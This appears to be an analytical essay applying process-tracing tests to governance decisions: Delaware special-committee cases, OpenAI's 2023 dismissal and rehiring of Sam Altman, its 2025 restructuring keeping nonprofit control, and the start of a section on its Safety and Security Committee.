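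The committee could also have withdrawn its recommendation before stockholders voted on the deal, but it did not. By the time of the vote, the shares were worth $3.75 billion. Southern Peru's results for the most recent year were 37% above the projections the committee had used, while Minera had not exceeded its own projections.

Strine attributed this passivity partly to the committee's instructions, which empowered it only to "evaluate" the proposal. Members came to believe they could only find a way to do Grupo México's deal or refuse it. He said they were in "the altered state of a controlled mindset," a phrase that Sullivan & Cromwell's *In re Southern Peru Copper Corporation Shareholder Derivative Litigation* (2011) repeated in its advice to clients. Mondaq's *Delaware Court of Chancery Awards $1.2 Billion Under Entire Fairness Standard* advised companies to give a committee broad authority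 to reject a proposal, negotiate all its terms and consider alternatives. The defendants appealed and lost. With interest, the judgment came to over $2 billion, according to National Law Review's *When a Special Committee Is Not So Special*.

*Special Committees and the "Controlled Mindset"*, a commentary on the case in the legal blog The Race to the Bottom, objected that "controlled mindset" was a conclusion and that Strine had offered no meaningful method for detecting improper influence. This is a fair criticism of the phrase, since nobody can observe a mindset directly, but Strine relied on more specific evidence. He compared the first demand with the final price, and checked what the committee did when its own adviser gave it bad news. A researcher could similarly check whether a safety committee that received a worrying test result asked for a different launch plan or for a different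 way of presenting the result.

*Tornetta v. Musk* (2024) concerned the pay plan that Tesla's board gave Elon Musk in 2018, initially valued at about $56 billion. Chancellor Kathaleen McCormick found that Musk had controlled the transaction, although he owned much less than half of Tesla. Katten's *Delaware Corporate Law at an Inflection Point* summarized her finding that his influence kept the board from negotiating at arm's length. Her evidence included Musk's close ties to the people who were supposed to bargain with him. Tesla's general counsel, who carried proposals between Musk and the directors, had been Musk's divorce lawyer. Directors said they had worked with Musk rather than against him.

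Musk lowered one of his demands during the process, but he testified that he had been negotiating against himself. The directors had not forced that reduction, which shows why a change in terms is weak evidence of bargaining.

O'Connell (2025) explained in *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Rescission of Elon Musk's Tesla Compensation Package* that Musk had the burden of showing that the plan was entirely fair and failed to carry it. That conclusion is narrower than a finding that the directors had no effect. Someone testing a claim of intervention should not adopt the same burden of proof, because a failure to prove that directors bargained does not show that they didn't.

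McCormick canceled the whole pay plan. Paul Weiss' *Delaware Supreme Court Restores Musk’s Tesla Compensation* reports that Tesla's stockholders voted for the plan again in June 2024, but she refused to change her decision, partly because she found the information they had received materially misleading. For process tracing, even a fully informed vote in 2024 would be no evidence of how hard directors had bargained six years earlier.

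On December 19, 2025, the Delaware Supreme Court reversed the cancellation, restored the grant in full and awarded $1 in nominal damages to the stockholder who had sued, according to Bell, Kristy and Grasso's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Court of Chancery's Rescission*. Skadden's *Delaware Supreme Court Restores Musk's 2018 Pay Package* (2025) reported that the justices had "varying views" on whether anyone had breached a duty, but all agreed that cancellation was the wrong remedy. The court avoided deciding whether the plan was fair, as Gibson Dunn's *Delaware Reinstates Musk's Pay Package, Slashes $345 Million Fee Award* (2025) noted. The appeal therefore neither confirmed nor rejected McCormick's account of how the board behaved. Her use of evidence is still instructive, but it has less authority than Strine's judgment, which survived its appeal.

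Both cases were about whether a deal was fair, which is a separate question from whether the committee changed it. A committee could win a real concession and still approve an unfair deal, or approve a fair deal without having improved it.

### A doubly decisive test for a release decision

No single document is likely to be doubly decisive for a claim that a committee delayed a model, but four records together could come close if the company kept them carefully.

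| Record | What it would establish | Why outsiders seldom see it |
|---|---|---|
| Management's final launch order, written after the safety tests and shortly before the committee met | Management intended to launch on March 3 | Launch plans are commercial secrets |
| The committee's dated demand for a specific change | The committee acted, and what it wanted | Board papers are confidential, and some contain legal advice |
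| Management's objections and its later order to delay the launch | Executives disagreed and then gave way | Executives may talk in person or delete their messages |
| A log of test results, incidents and calls from regulators or partners between the two orders | Whether anything else could have changed the plan | It may reveal security flaws or private negotiations |

If the committee caused the delay, a company with good records should have management's launch order, the committee's demand for a delay, and management's objection to that demand. Its log should also contain no other event that would explain the change. The launch order and the objection would be unlikely if management had already decided to wait. The log is necessary because the other three records would look much the same if a regulator had called an hour after the committee's demand and caused the delay.

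For a researcher or auditor with full access to the company's files, this test is doubly decisive. The chance of finding this combination might be 0.90 if the committee caused the delay and 0.02 if it did not. Finding it would then raise the claim's probability from 20% to 92%, and failing to find it would cut the probability to about 2%. For outsiders, it is only a smoking-gun test. They would be persuaded just as much if the company published the records, but if the records stayed private, outsiders could infer almost nothing from their absence, as with the sealed minutes discussed earlier.

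Even a company that is happy to announce a delay has a reason to withhold the documents that would prove the committee caused it. Those documents might show that executives wanted to release a model the committee considered unsafe, which could help anyone who later sued the company.

Even a trial may not produce all the evidence. In the Southern Peru case, the defendants handed over most of the minutes from the committee's last three months only in January 2011, over six years after the deal and well after the deadline for evidence. Strine blamed a lack of diligence rather than bad faith. The plaintiff's lawyer admitted that he had not pressed for the minutes because their absence helped his case, and the two sides agreed to keep the late minutes out of evidence. The defendants never produced minutes of two other meetings they said had taken place. The Goldman Sachs banker who had advised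 the committee refused to travel to Delaware to testify.

*Musk v. Altman* had similar gaps. Sutskever testified that he had sent his memo to the directors as a disappearing email because he worried about leaks. The 52-page memo survived, but he had also written a memo criticizing Brockman, which Musk's lawyers had not received when they questioned him. Sutskever's lawyer replied that they had never asked for it.

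## What did OpenAI's board change by dismissing Sam Altman?

A governance body can change a decision without producing a lasting outcome, which is one that still differs, months later, from what would have happened if the body had not acted. If a board cancels a launch on Monday and management reverses the cancellation on Friday, the board intervened, but a month later users have the same model they would have had anyway. Lasting outcomes need a separate test because they depend on how everyone else responds. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman on November 17, 2023, and agreed on November 21 to rehire him, so the test for a changed decision and the test for a lasting outcome may give different answers.

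### From private complaints to a vote

Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, had objected to Altman's management for over a year. In a document dated September 30, 2022, which she apparently shared with him, she wrote that "constant panic" about projects, people and goals was producing chaos (Field, 2026, *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster*). Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, had considered proposing Altman's removal for at least a year. He testified in his October 2025 deposition that he had been waiting until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam."

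Several departures gave him that majority. The six remaining directors were Altman, Greg Brockman, Sutskever and three independent members: Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and the technology executive Adam D'Angelo. Sutskever took his concerns to the independent directors, who asked for supporting screenshots. He put them in the 52-page memo described earlier, which he kept from Altman because he feared Altman would make the discussions "disappear."

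Toner's seat was also in doubt. In October 2023 she published an article that criticized OpenAI and, as Sutskever recalled, praised Anthropic. Sutskever discussed with Altman whether to ask her to leave the board, and at one point supported the idea. Toner said in 2024 that Altman had lied to other directors to push her off the board (Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*).

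On November 16 Toner, McCauley, D'Angelo and Sutskever signed a document that ended Altman's employment and named Murati interim chief executive. The board dismissed him at a virtual meeting the next day and announced that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. It also removed Brockman as chair and director, and he quit as OpenAI's president in response, according to the Los Angeles Times article *OpenAI has 'full confidence' in CEO Sam Altman after investigation* (2024).

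### The dismissal unravels

Executives soon told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Sutskever testified that Toner disagreed, saying it could be consistent with the mission. He also described a brief discussion that weekend of a merger in which Anthropic would have taken over OpenAI's leadership. He opposed it and said the other directors were "a lot more supportive," but the discussion ended after Anthropic raised practical obstacles. He did not know which company had approached the other first.

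On Sunday, November 19, the board issued a statement standing by its decision. Murati refused to sign it. Her text messages with Altman indicate that she had rehired him while she was interim chief executive, and that D'Angelo knew. The board then replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch. Early on Monday, Murati told Altman that things looked "directionally very bad" for his return.

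Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had offered to hire every OpenAI employee to work under Altman. More than 750 employees signed a letter threatening to accept unless all the directors resigned. Murati signed first, and Sutskever signed too. On November 21 the board agreed to rehire Altman and Brockman. Altman returned as chief executive without a board seat. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor and the former U.S. Treasury secretary Larry Summers joined.

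### Did the board overrule management?

The first claim to test is that the board took a decision management did not want. A rival explanation is that Altman had already agreed to leave and the board only formalized his departure. The signed document of November 16 and Altman's efforts to return are together doubly decisive against this explanation. The document shows what the directors did and when, and an executive who had chosen to leave is unlikely to have spent the weekend negotiating to come back. Altman did text Murati that he was "still willing to just walk away if that helps," but he wrote this after the dismissal, so it is weak evidence of his plans before it.

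A better rival explanation is that other executives had decided to remove Altman and used the board to do it. Sutskever, who was both an executive and a director, testified that he wanted Altman fired. Murati supplied most of his screenshots. According to Field, Toner testified that both executives' concerns had materially advanced the board's own.

But Murati also testified that she had wanted Altman to stay. She may have hoped that the directors would make him a better manager without removing him, or she may have changed her mind when the staff revolted. Her 2022 document fits the first possibility, since in it she asked Altman to communicate better and use official channels. Either way, there is no evidence that management as a group had agreed on his removal before the directors voted.

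The claim therefore passes, but the independent directors did not make the decision alone. They held only three of the six seats, so they needed a fourth vote, which came from Sutskever, who reported to Altman. The board still intervened, but this is poor evidence that independent directors could have dismissed Altman without an ally in management.

Shear's appointment is a less certain example. Many employees opposed it, and the staff letter called replacing Murati "against the best interests of the company." But Toner testified that Murati had not wanted to remain interim chief executive unless the board could "legitimize" its decision, so she might have given up the position anyway.

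### Why did the directors act?

Toner, McCauley, Sutskever and Murati all testified that Altman's honesty was a problem, but they drew different conclusions from it. Fortune (2026) reported that Toner said the directors had spoken of "a pattern of behavior" with no single cause, which included problems with his honesty and his resistance to oversight. McCauley listed lies, resistance to oversight and complaints from senior leaders, and described "repeated crisis events" that stemmed from his behavior. Sutskever's memo accused Altman of lying to his executives, undermining them and setting them against one another.

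Murati's complaint was similar to Sutskever's. She testified that Altman told one person one thing and another person the opposite, according to Khaleej Times. But she called her concerns "completely management related" and said she had been asking Altman to lead with clarity. Altman denied that he had tried to deceive the board and spoke of "misunderstandings," KEYT reported.

These four accounts are not all independent evidence. Much of what Sutskever told the directors came from Murati, and he did not check it. His memo included a claim that the startup investor Y Combinator had pushed Altman out for similar behavior. Murati had attributed this claim to Brad Lightcap, another OpenAI executive, but Sutskever never asked Lightcap about it. Sutskever also suggested in the memo other people for the directors to consult, but he could not recall the board discussing whether to do so.

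However, Toner and McCauley had their own reasons for dismissing Altman. Both were directors when OpenAI released ChatGPT without telling the board, and Toner has said that Altman did not disclose his ownership of OpenAI's startup fund. Their testimony that he resisted oversight therefore deserves more weight than their agreement with Sutskever about how he treated executives they seldom saw.

The directors may also have been trying to save Toner's seat. The dispute over her article came only weeks before the vote, and if an ally of Altman had replaced her, his critics would have lost their majority. But Sutskever had been considering Altman's removal long before the article appeared, so the dispute may better explain why the directors acted in November than why they wanted him gone.

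### Was safety a reason?

On December 8, 2023, a special committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review the dismissal. The firm interviewed dozens of people and examined more than 30,000 documents. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of the findings, which attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust between the board and Altman. WilmerHale found that the decision "did not arise out of concerns regarding product safety or security." The firm also ruled out worries about how fast OpenAI was developing its technology, about its financial position, and about what it had told investors, customers and partners.

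This seems to conflict with what the former directors said under oath. McCauley testified that she had doubted whether the nonprofit's board was exercising meaningful oversight at a time when the stakes for AI safety "were going to get a lot higher." Toner was unimpressed by the company's safety reviews. According to Lopatto (2026), she said in her deposition that the methods of OpenAI's safety board became "somewhat less slapdash" over time.

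The accounts are easier to reconcile if safety was one of the subjects on which the directors did not trust Altman. Field listed OpenAI's safety processes among the things Altman had allegedly lied about or left out, and Sutskever's memo included the dispute over the safety review of GPT-4 Turbo. A director can dismiss an executive for giving unreliable answers about safety reviews without thinking any particular product is dangerous. On this reading, the directors cared more about honesty because AI might be dangerous, but they were not trying to stop a specific model.

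None of these four accounts supports the popular story that the board dismissed Altman to halt a dangerous breakthrough, and WilmerHale's finding contradicts it. If the story were true, the directors would probably have mentioned the breakthrough in their deliberations and would have had a strong reason to name it when employees demanded an explanation.

WilmerHale also concluded that the board's November 17 announcement accurately stated its reasons. That supports the view that the directors sincerely doubted Altman's candor, but it is not a finding that he lied to them. The firm found that the directors acted within their "broad discretion" in dismissing him, and that his conduct "did not mandate removal." These findings are consistent because a board may dismiss a chief executive it no longer trusts without being obliged to.

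The review deserves some caution. Taylor and Summers had joined the board as part of the settlement that restored Altman, though Sutskever said he had no reason to doubt their independence. The special committee then recommended that the full board endorse Altman's rehiring. A finding that he had to be removed would have undermined the arrangement that put them on the board. OpenAI published only a summary of about a page, so outsiders cannot check how WilmerHale separated a loss of trust from worries about safety.

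### What was still different in March 2024?

The second claim is that the board changed the company's course. The table compares how four areas stood on three dates with how they would probably have stood if the directors had not dismissed Altman.

| | November 20, 2023 | End of November 2023 | After March 8, 2024 | Probable position in March 2024 without the dismissal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman | Neither chief executive nor director | Chief executive, not a director | Chief executive and director | Chief executive and director |
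| Other directors | Toner, McCauley, Sutskever, D'Angelo | D'Angelo, Taylor, Summers | The same three, plus three new members | Brockman, Sutskever, McCauley and D'Angelo; perhaps Toner; perhaps some new members |
| Outside review | None | None | Complete | None |
| Control over releases | No known change | No known change | No new power announced | Probably the same |

Altman's formal position changed the least. He was back as chief executive within days and on the board after 16 weeks. He may have returned with more influence, since hundreds of employees had shown they would follow him elsewhere. He may also have faced closer supervision from more experienced directors. Testing either possibility would require evidence of how the new board handled disagreements with him.

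Board membership changed the most. Of Altman's critics on the board, only D'Angelo kept his seat. Brockman seems to have stayed off the board longer than Altman. Fortune (2024) reported in March that both men would rejoin, but OpenAI's announcement named only Altman. The new members that month were Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Nicole Seligman and Fidji Simo, who had led or advised large organizations.

Some of this would probably have happened anyway. The board was small after the earlier departures and likely to grow, and Toner might have lost her seat over the article. But it is hard to see why Brockman, Sutskever and McCauley would all have left by March without the crisis. The dismissal therefore almost certainly changed who governed OpenAI, though not in the way supporters of the dismissal wanted. Piedmont Exedra reported that Rosie Campbell, the former OpenAI employee, testified that the new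 directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as those they replaced.

The WilmerHale review is the easiest lasting effect to trace to the dismissal, because without a dismissal there would have been nothing to review. When the review ended, the board announced new governance guidelines, a stronger conflict-of-interest policy, an anonymous whistleblower hotline and several new committees. These changes are harder to attribute to the dismissal, because a company growing as quickly as OpenAI might have adopted most of them within a year or two anyway. The board also did not say in its announcement which of them, if any, came from WilmerHale's findings.

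The evidence of an effect is weakest for model releases. None of the changes the board announced in March 2024 gave it a new power to stop or delay a model. The board formed the Safety and Security Committee later that year, so someone could argue that the dismissal led to new directors, who created the committee, which then delayed models. Each step in that argument needs evidence that it would not have happened otherwise. The old directors might have created a similar committee, and might also have been stricter.

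Dismissing Altman therefore changed OpenAI's leadership for a few days and the membership of its board for much longer. There is no good evidence that it changed how the company released its models. The merger with Anthropic would have been a much larger change, but it never went beyond a short discussion.

### Powerless or badly prepared?

Many people concluded from Altman's return that a nonprofit board cannot control a valuable AI company. If so, any attempt to remove him would have failed, because employees and Microsoft could threaten to rebuild the company elsewhere. The alternative is that this board lost because it prepared and explained its decision badly. In *OpenAI*, thezvi took the second view, blaming the board's refusal to explain itself and especially Murati's failure to support the directors after helping to start the process.

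The directors made mistakes. WilmerHale found that they had acted on a shortened schedule, without warning important stakeholders, conducting a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond. They had not expected to destabilize the company. Sutskever testified that the process was rushed because the board was inexperienced, and that he had not expected employees "to feel strongly either way." The board also appointed Murati interim chief executive without making sure that she would defend its decision. According to Field, Toner complained that Murati had waited to see "which way the wind would blow" without realizing that her support could decide the outcome.

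But these well-documented mistakes do not establish that better preparation would have worked, because a board that was going to lose anyway could have made them too. Suppose the chance of seeing mistakes this serious was 90% if poor preparation caused the reversal and 60% if the board would have lost regardless. The likelihood ratio would be only 1.5, which is weak evidence that poor preparation was the cause.

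Murati's and Sutskever's actions provide some evidence for the pessimistic view. Both knew the case against Altman in detail and still signed the letter demanding that the directors resign. Sutskever said he had reversed himself to keep the company from being destroyed, and Murati testified that she feared it was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart." A fuller explanation could have told them little new about Altman. But if it had persuaded other employees, fewer might have threatened to leave, and the two executives would have had less reason to fear a collapse.

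The staff letter gives some support to the other view, since its signers objected to "the process through which you terminated Sam Altman." Employees who complain about a process might accept a better one, but they might also choose that complaint because it sounds more principled than loyalty to a chief executive or concern for the value of their shares. Messages that employees sent one another before the letter circulated would be better evidence. The board probably lost their support by staying silent if many had asked what Altman had done and said they would wait for an answer, but probably not if most had decided to follow him whatever the answer.

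Microsoft's internal messages could be even more useful, because its offer made the employees' threat credible. They might show that Nadella's advisers wanted to support the board but could not learn its reasons, in which case a briefing beforehand might have prevented the offer. But if the advisers had resolved to keep Altman in charge of the technology under any circumstances, a briefing would only have given them more time to organize. Pressure also came from inside OpenAI. Toner said that a company lawyer had tried to intimidate her, according to *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced* (Robison, 2023).

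The claim that the board was completely powerless is too strong. The employees demanded that every director resign, but D'Angelo stayed, and Altman returned without his board seat. During the negotiations, Altman told Murati that he and Nadella had rejected an arrangement D'Angelo proposed, so the two sides were bargaining over terms. Drafts of the agreement would show how much the directors won. If Altman first insisted on returning to the board and then gave way, the directors still had some power after the staff revolt. If he offered to stay off the board from the beginning, his temporary absence was not much of a concession.

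Better preparation would also have made the dismissal easier to block. Sutskever kept his memo secret because he thought Altman would stop the directors if he found out. A full inquiry, with warnings to Microsoft and a hearing for Altman, would have given Altman weeks to win over a director, and he needed only one to keep his job.

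## Who kept OpenAI's nonprofit in control in 2025?

After the 2023 crisis, OpenAI's new directors had to decide whether a nonprofit should control the company. The nonprofit had controlled OpenAI's for-profit arm since 2019. On December 27, 2024, OpenAI (2024) announced a plan to turn that arm into a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares. The corporation would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business." The nonprofit would own some shares and hire staff for charitable work in fields such as health care, education and science.

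On May 5, 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all. The for-profit arm would still become a public benefit corporation, but the nonprofit would control it as well as own a large stake in it. In October, the attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to object to the revised plan in return for 20 concessions.

Because OpenAI published both plans, there is no doubt that it reversed itself. It is much less clear who caused the reversal.

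### Whose plan was it?

OpenAI presented the December plan as its board's own evaluation of the company's structure. Ghaffary (2024), in *OpenAI considers morphing into a for-profit business that risks triggering Elon Musk*, also reported that the board was considering the plan, though that probably came from the same announcement. If the board supported the plan in December, in May it reversed its own position rather than overruling management. A director who claimed to have saved the nonprofit's control from Altman would need evidence of a dispute, such as a document in which executives defended the December plan after the directors had turned against it, but no such document is public.

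Bret Taylor, the board's chair, wrote in May that the board had made its decision "after hearing from civic leaders and engaging in constructive dialogue" with the two attorneys general. Altman told employees the same thing in almost the same words. The two statements appeared together on OpenAI's website, so they count as one piece of evidence. Both men wrote only that the decision came after those conversations, not that the board would have decided differently without them.

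OpenAI had a reason to thank the attorneys general whether or not they had changed the board's mind, since it still needed them not to object. Suppose there was an 80% chance of public thanks if the attorneys general had changed the board's mind, and a 50% chance if the board had changed its mind without them. The likelihood ratio is then 1.6, so a reader who was 50% confident that they had changed it would become 62% confident. Taylor and Altman's silence about Musk is even weaker evidence about his influence, because a company seldom credits someone who is suing it.

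### The possible causes

At least five things could have led to the reversal, and each should have left records.

| Possible cause | What OpenAI's files or other records should contain if it mattered | What is public |
|---|---|---|
| The board's own judgment | Directors' criticism of the December plan, dated before any official objected | No such criticism |
| The attorneys general | A dated objection, and a revised plan that answered it | That negotiations took place, but not what either side first asked for |
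| Musk's lawsuit and takeover bid | Board papers or legal advice giving either as a reason to keep control | A press report that OpenAI considered new voting powers after the bid |
| Campaigns by former staff and civic groups | Notes of meetings with critics, and changes that matched their requests | Thanks to unnamed "civic leaders" |
| Investors' terms | Investors' agreement to fund a company under nonprofit control | That investors wanted ordinary shares |

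The attorneys general have the strongest claim. In *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), California Attorney General Rob Bonta wrote that his office had spent a year and a half investigating OpenAI's first plan and then its revised one, with "extensive negotiations." The investigation therefore began around spring 2024, so it easily passes the timing test. But it was already under way when OpenAI announced the December plan, so the investigation alone had not deterred the board. If the officials caused the reversal, they probably did something more between December and May, such as telling OpenAI that they would oppose the plan. The date of any such warning is the most important missing fact in the case.

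Musk's lawsuit, which sought an injunction against the conversion, put pressure on OpenAI during the same months. At a hearing on February 4, 2025, Judge Gonzalez Rogers indicated that she would probably refuse, but said that "something is going to trial in this case," according to Law360's *OpenAI Judge Rips Musk's 'Broad' Bid To Block For-Profit* (2025). She later denied the injunction because it was a "toss-up" whether a charitable trust had ever existed. But she offered to hold a trial on that claim as early as the fall, given the harm an unlawful conversion could do, as Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity* reported. OpenAI could proceed, but a court might later find the conversion illegal.

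The lawsuit and the attorneys general were at least formally separate. In April 2025, OpenAI informed the court in its *Statement of Recent Decision* (2025) that California's attorney general had denied Musk relator status, which would have let him sue on the state's behalf. The denial is hardly evidence that the office approved of the December plan, since it could oppose the plan without wanting Musk as its representative.

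Musk also tried to buy OpenAI for $97.4 billion. DW reported Taylor's testimony that a consortium led by Musk's company xAI had made a formal offer. According to Lopatto (2026), Taylor testified that the nonprofit's board rejected it because the board did not think one person should control the mission. This is sworn evidence that the directors cared who controlled OpenAI, but weak evidence that they wanted the nonprofit to control it, because they could have rejected Musk and still handed control to a corporation with many shareholders.

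The bid matters mainly because it may have changed the baseline plan. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) cited a Financial Times report from February 17, 2025, that OpenAI was considering giving the nonprofit power to hire and fire the corporation's directors. The newspaper suggested that one motive was to fend off a hostile takeover. If the report was right, OpenAI was already moving away from the December plan eleven weeks before it announced the reversal. Using the December plan as the baseline would then credit the attorneys general with a change that Musk's offer had prompted. But they may also have raised the question of control before February, so both could have contributed.

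Critics had attacked the plan from the start. The Decoder's *OpenAI's pivot to "public benefit" model draws criticism from former executives* (2024) reported that Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's head of AI policy, saw "red flags" and worried that the corporation might become a "normal company." In April 2025, Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, from a group of former employees and other advocates, asked the attorneys general to intervene and "demand answers to fundamental questions" about how the restructuring would serve OpenAI's charitable purpose. OpenAI reversed itself within weeks. That timing is consistent with the letter having influenced the decision, but California's investigation was already about a year old.

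These campaigners would mostly have influenced OpenAI through the attorneys general. To show that the letter mattered, a researcher would need evidence that the officials took a tougher position after reading it, or asked for something new. Others were writing to them too. The News International reported that Meta, an OpenAI competitor, had urged California's attorney general to block the conversion. The "civic leaders" whom Taylor thanked may have been people OpenAI chose to consult, with no connection to the letter.

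Pressure from investors explains the December plan better than it explains the reversal. OpenAI wrote in December that investors "need conventional equity" at the scale of funding it now sought. In May, Altman announced that ordinary stock would replace the old structure, which had capped investors' profits. Investors could therefore get much of what they wanted without the nonprofit giving up control, which probably made the reversal easier. It is unknown whether they accepted nonprofit control willingly. Altman wrote that OpenAI still had to discuss the details with Microsoft, and Fast Company (2025) reported that Microsoft would have to approve the new structure.

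### What the trial left out

Taylor was probably the witness best placed to explain the reversal. In the published accounts of his May 2026 testimony, he discussed Musk's offer and the benefits of the restructuring but did not explain why the board changed its plan. Lopatto reported that Taylor said the restructuring let the nonprofit sell shares to fund its work, including Alzheimer's research.

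When asked whether the nonprofit had staff working on AI safety research, Taylor replied that it was a "grantmaking organization" and that the corporation was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety." Not For Private Gain objected that this ignored the nonprofit's duty to oversee the corporation. Taylor's description resembles the nonprofit's role in the December plan, so it is some evidence that the board never became strongly attached to nonprofit control. But Taylor was answering a question about research staff, and he might have described the nonprofit differently if a lawyer had asked about oversight.

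The judge's pretrial limits on evidence about the attorneys general made a fuller explanation unlikely. The subject still came up after one of Musk's expert witnesses testified about the 2025 restructuring, including the end of the profit caps, and OpenAI wanted to tell the jury what the attorneys general had concluded. "We're in mud," the judge said, according to Lopatto. She also decided to strike Jared Birchall's testimony about the takeover bid because Birchall, who manages Musk's finances, had no personal knowledge of it, Swift (2026) reported.

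### Could the board and the attorneys general both have caused it?

OpenAI's board decided to keep the nonprofit in control, but it may have done so because the attorneys general could have blocked the alternative. In Zaks's terms, the two explanations are congruent, because the causes interact. The attorneys general had no vote on the board, so their objection could change the plan only if the directors gave way or a court made them. Without the objection, the directors might have had no reason to change the plan. If both are true, the board's decision and the objection were each necessary, and it makes little sense to ask which of them really kept the nonprofit in control.

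Two counterfactual questions help to separate their contributions. The first is what the board would have done if the attorneys general had not objected. The board would probably have transferred at least some of the nonprofit's control to the corporation. The directors had published a plan to do so, and their commercial reason for it was no weaker in May. They might still have given the nonprofit special voting rights to keep Musk out. But the nonprofit could have held those rights without any say over safety, and the rights would mostly have protected the existing directors. The Financial Times noted that companies commonly issue them to "entrench the power of founders."

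The lawsuit or critics' arguments might also have led the directors to keep full nonprofit control even without any objection. Nobody has produced a document or testimony that supports this, but the relevant board papers are private, so the lack of public support is only weak evidence against it.

If the board had insisted on its December plan, the attorneys general could have gone to court. Kathleen Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, later said that "we are not shy to go into the courtroom" to benefit the public. OpenAI might have won. But while the case went on, or if OpenAI dropped the plan, the company would probably have kept its existing structure, in which the nonprofit controlled the whole business. This structure was the reversion point, the arrangement that would apply without a new one. The attorneys general could therefore preserve the nonprofit's control without the board's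 cooperation, at least for a while, just by making the plan slow and risky. Delay was expensive for OpenAI because it wanted to raise money on new terms.

The officials did need the board's agreement to get anything new. A successful lawsuit against the December plan might have left the old structure in place, but it would not necessarily have produced annual public reports or regular meetings with executives. The officials also could not make directors use their control well. The board's cooperation mattered much more for the agreements of October 2025 than for the reversal in May.

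### The October agreements

OpenAI had already promised in May that the nonprofit would keep control, so the May plan is the baseline for judging what the October agreements changed. Crediting those agreements with every improvement since December would count the May reversal twice.

Not For Private Gain compares the old structure, the December plan and the final outcome. The May column below comes from OpenAI's announcement.

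| Subject | Before the restructuring | December 2024 plan | May 2025 plan | After October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mission or profit | Mission came first | Directors would balance the two | Directors would consider both | Only the mission counts in safety and security decisions |
| Nonprofit's control | Managed the whole business | A minority shareholder's powers | "Control," without details | Appoints directors, can remove them, and approves safety and security decisions |
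| OpenAI's Charter, its 2018 statement of principles | In force | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | The corporation must adopt it |
| Majority of independent directors | Yes | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Required |
| Control of artificial general intelligence | Belonged to the nonprofit | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | No separate right |

Several of the 20 concessions preserved what OpenAI already had. The company had to keep its headquarters in California, leave the nonprofit's mission unchanged and retain the Safety and Security Committee, whose powers had to be "consistent with current practice." Each of these concessions counts as an intervention only if OpenAI would otherwise have dropped what it preserved, for example if the company had been thinking of moving its headquarters out of California.

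The Charter is a harder case. It commits OpenAI to stop competing with and start helping another safety-conscious project if that project comes close to building artificial general intelligence first. A lawyer in the Delaware attorney general's office told the Financial Times that "the charter was important to us" and called it one of the key concessions. This is direct evidence of what the office wanted, but the lawyer had an interest in the agreement looking strong. OpenAI had not mentioned the Charter in either plan, but leaving it out of a short announcement does not show that the company meant to abandon it.

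The clearest change to OpenAI's own proposal concerns profit. In May, OpenAI described a public benefit corporation as one that "has to consider the interests of both shareholders and the mission." Under the October agreements, the corporation's directors may not consider shareholders' financial interests when deciding safety and security questions. The attorneys general required this rule, according to Not For Private Gain, and it is specific and burdensome enough that OpenAI is unlikely to have volunteered it. OpenAI's first draft of the agreement would show whether the officials caused the change. They did if the rule was missing from that draft and appeared in their comments.

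Other terms created new duties. The corporation must publish a report on its progress toward the mission at least once a year, which Delaware law does not require of public benefit corporations. Senior executives must be available to meet the attorneys general every quarter, and members of one of the nonprofit's committees must be available twice a year. The nonprofit must give 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, and the attorneys general can hire experts at OpenAI's expense to examine the deal. These terms are good evidence that the attorneys general bargained, because an ordinary company would have little reason to offer them unprompted, but they are no evidence that the nonprofit's board bargained with management.

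Much of the increase in the nonprofit's financial stake during 2025 came from the company's higher value. In January the Financial Times reported that the stake might be worth about $30 billion, or 9% to 19% of the company, depending on the valuation. In October it was 26%, worth $130 billion. At 9% to 19% of a $500 billion company, the nonprofit would have held $45 billion to $95 billion, so the larger percentage accounts for the other $35 billion to $85 billion. Not For Private Gain's list of the concessions does not include the stake. OpenAI had said in December 2024 and May 2025 that independent financial advisers would help determine its size, and they may have been responsible for the larger share.

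### A preserved nonprofit or a public loss?

Altman wrote in May 2025 that OpenAI was founded as a nonprofit, that a nonprofit controlled it, and that this "will not change." According to OpenAI, the restructuring simplified how it raised money and gave the nonprofit far more to spend, and the nonprofit kept the control it had always had. Law360's *Some OpenAI Defenses Nixed In 'Over-Litigated' Musk Suit* reported that Musk's lawyers dismissed the May announcement as a "cosmetic restructuring."

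In November 2025, Not For Private Gain called the outcome "a substantial improvement" on the original proposal, but in September 2026 it called the same outcome "a major loss for the public". These judgments are consistent because they use different baselines. Compared with the December plan, the nonprofit gained the power to choose the corporation's directors and approve safety decisions. But it lost the direct management of the business, the claim to all profits above the caps and the right to govern artificial general intelligence that it had held until October 2025. Altman's assurance that nothing would change is accurate only if "control" means the power to appoint directors and oversee safety, which is much less than the nonprofit had before.

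Even the nonprofit's power over the corporation's directors has limits. Other shareholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of the board in any 12 months. Nearly all of the nonprofit's directors also sat on the corporation's board, so they were mostly appointing themselves. Not For Private Gain warned that if those directors were loyal mainly to the corporation, the nonprofit's control would be "effectively meaningless" and would mainly strengthen them against large shareholders such as Microsoft. The Financial Times had suggested a similar purpose in February 2025, when OpenAI was trying to keep Musk out.

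## Did OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee delay models?

Since October 2025, the Safety and Security Committee has been the main way for OpenAI's nonprofit to influence model releases. The most specific public account of the committee using its power is Zico Kolter's testimony in *Musk v. Altman*, which Not For Private Gain quoted from pages 2169 and 2170 of the trial transcript.

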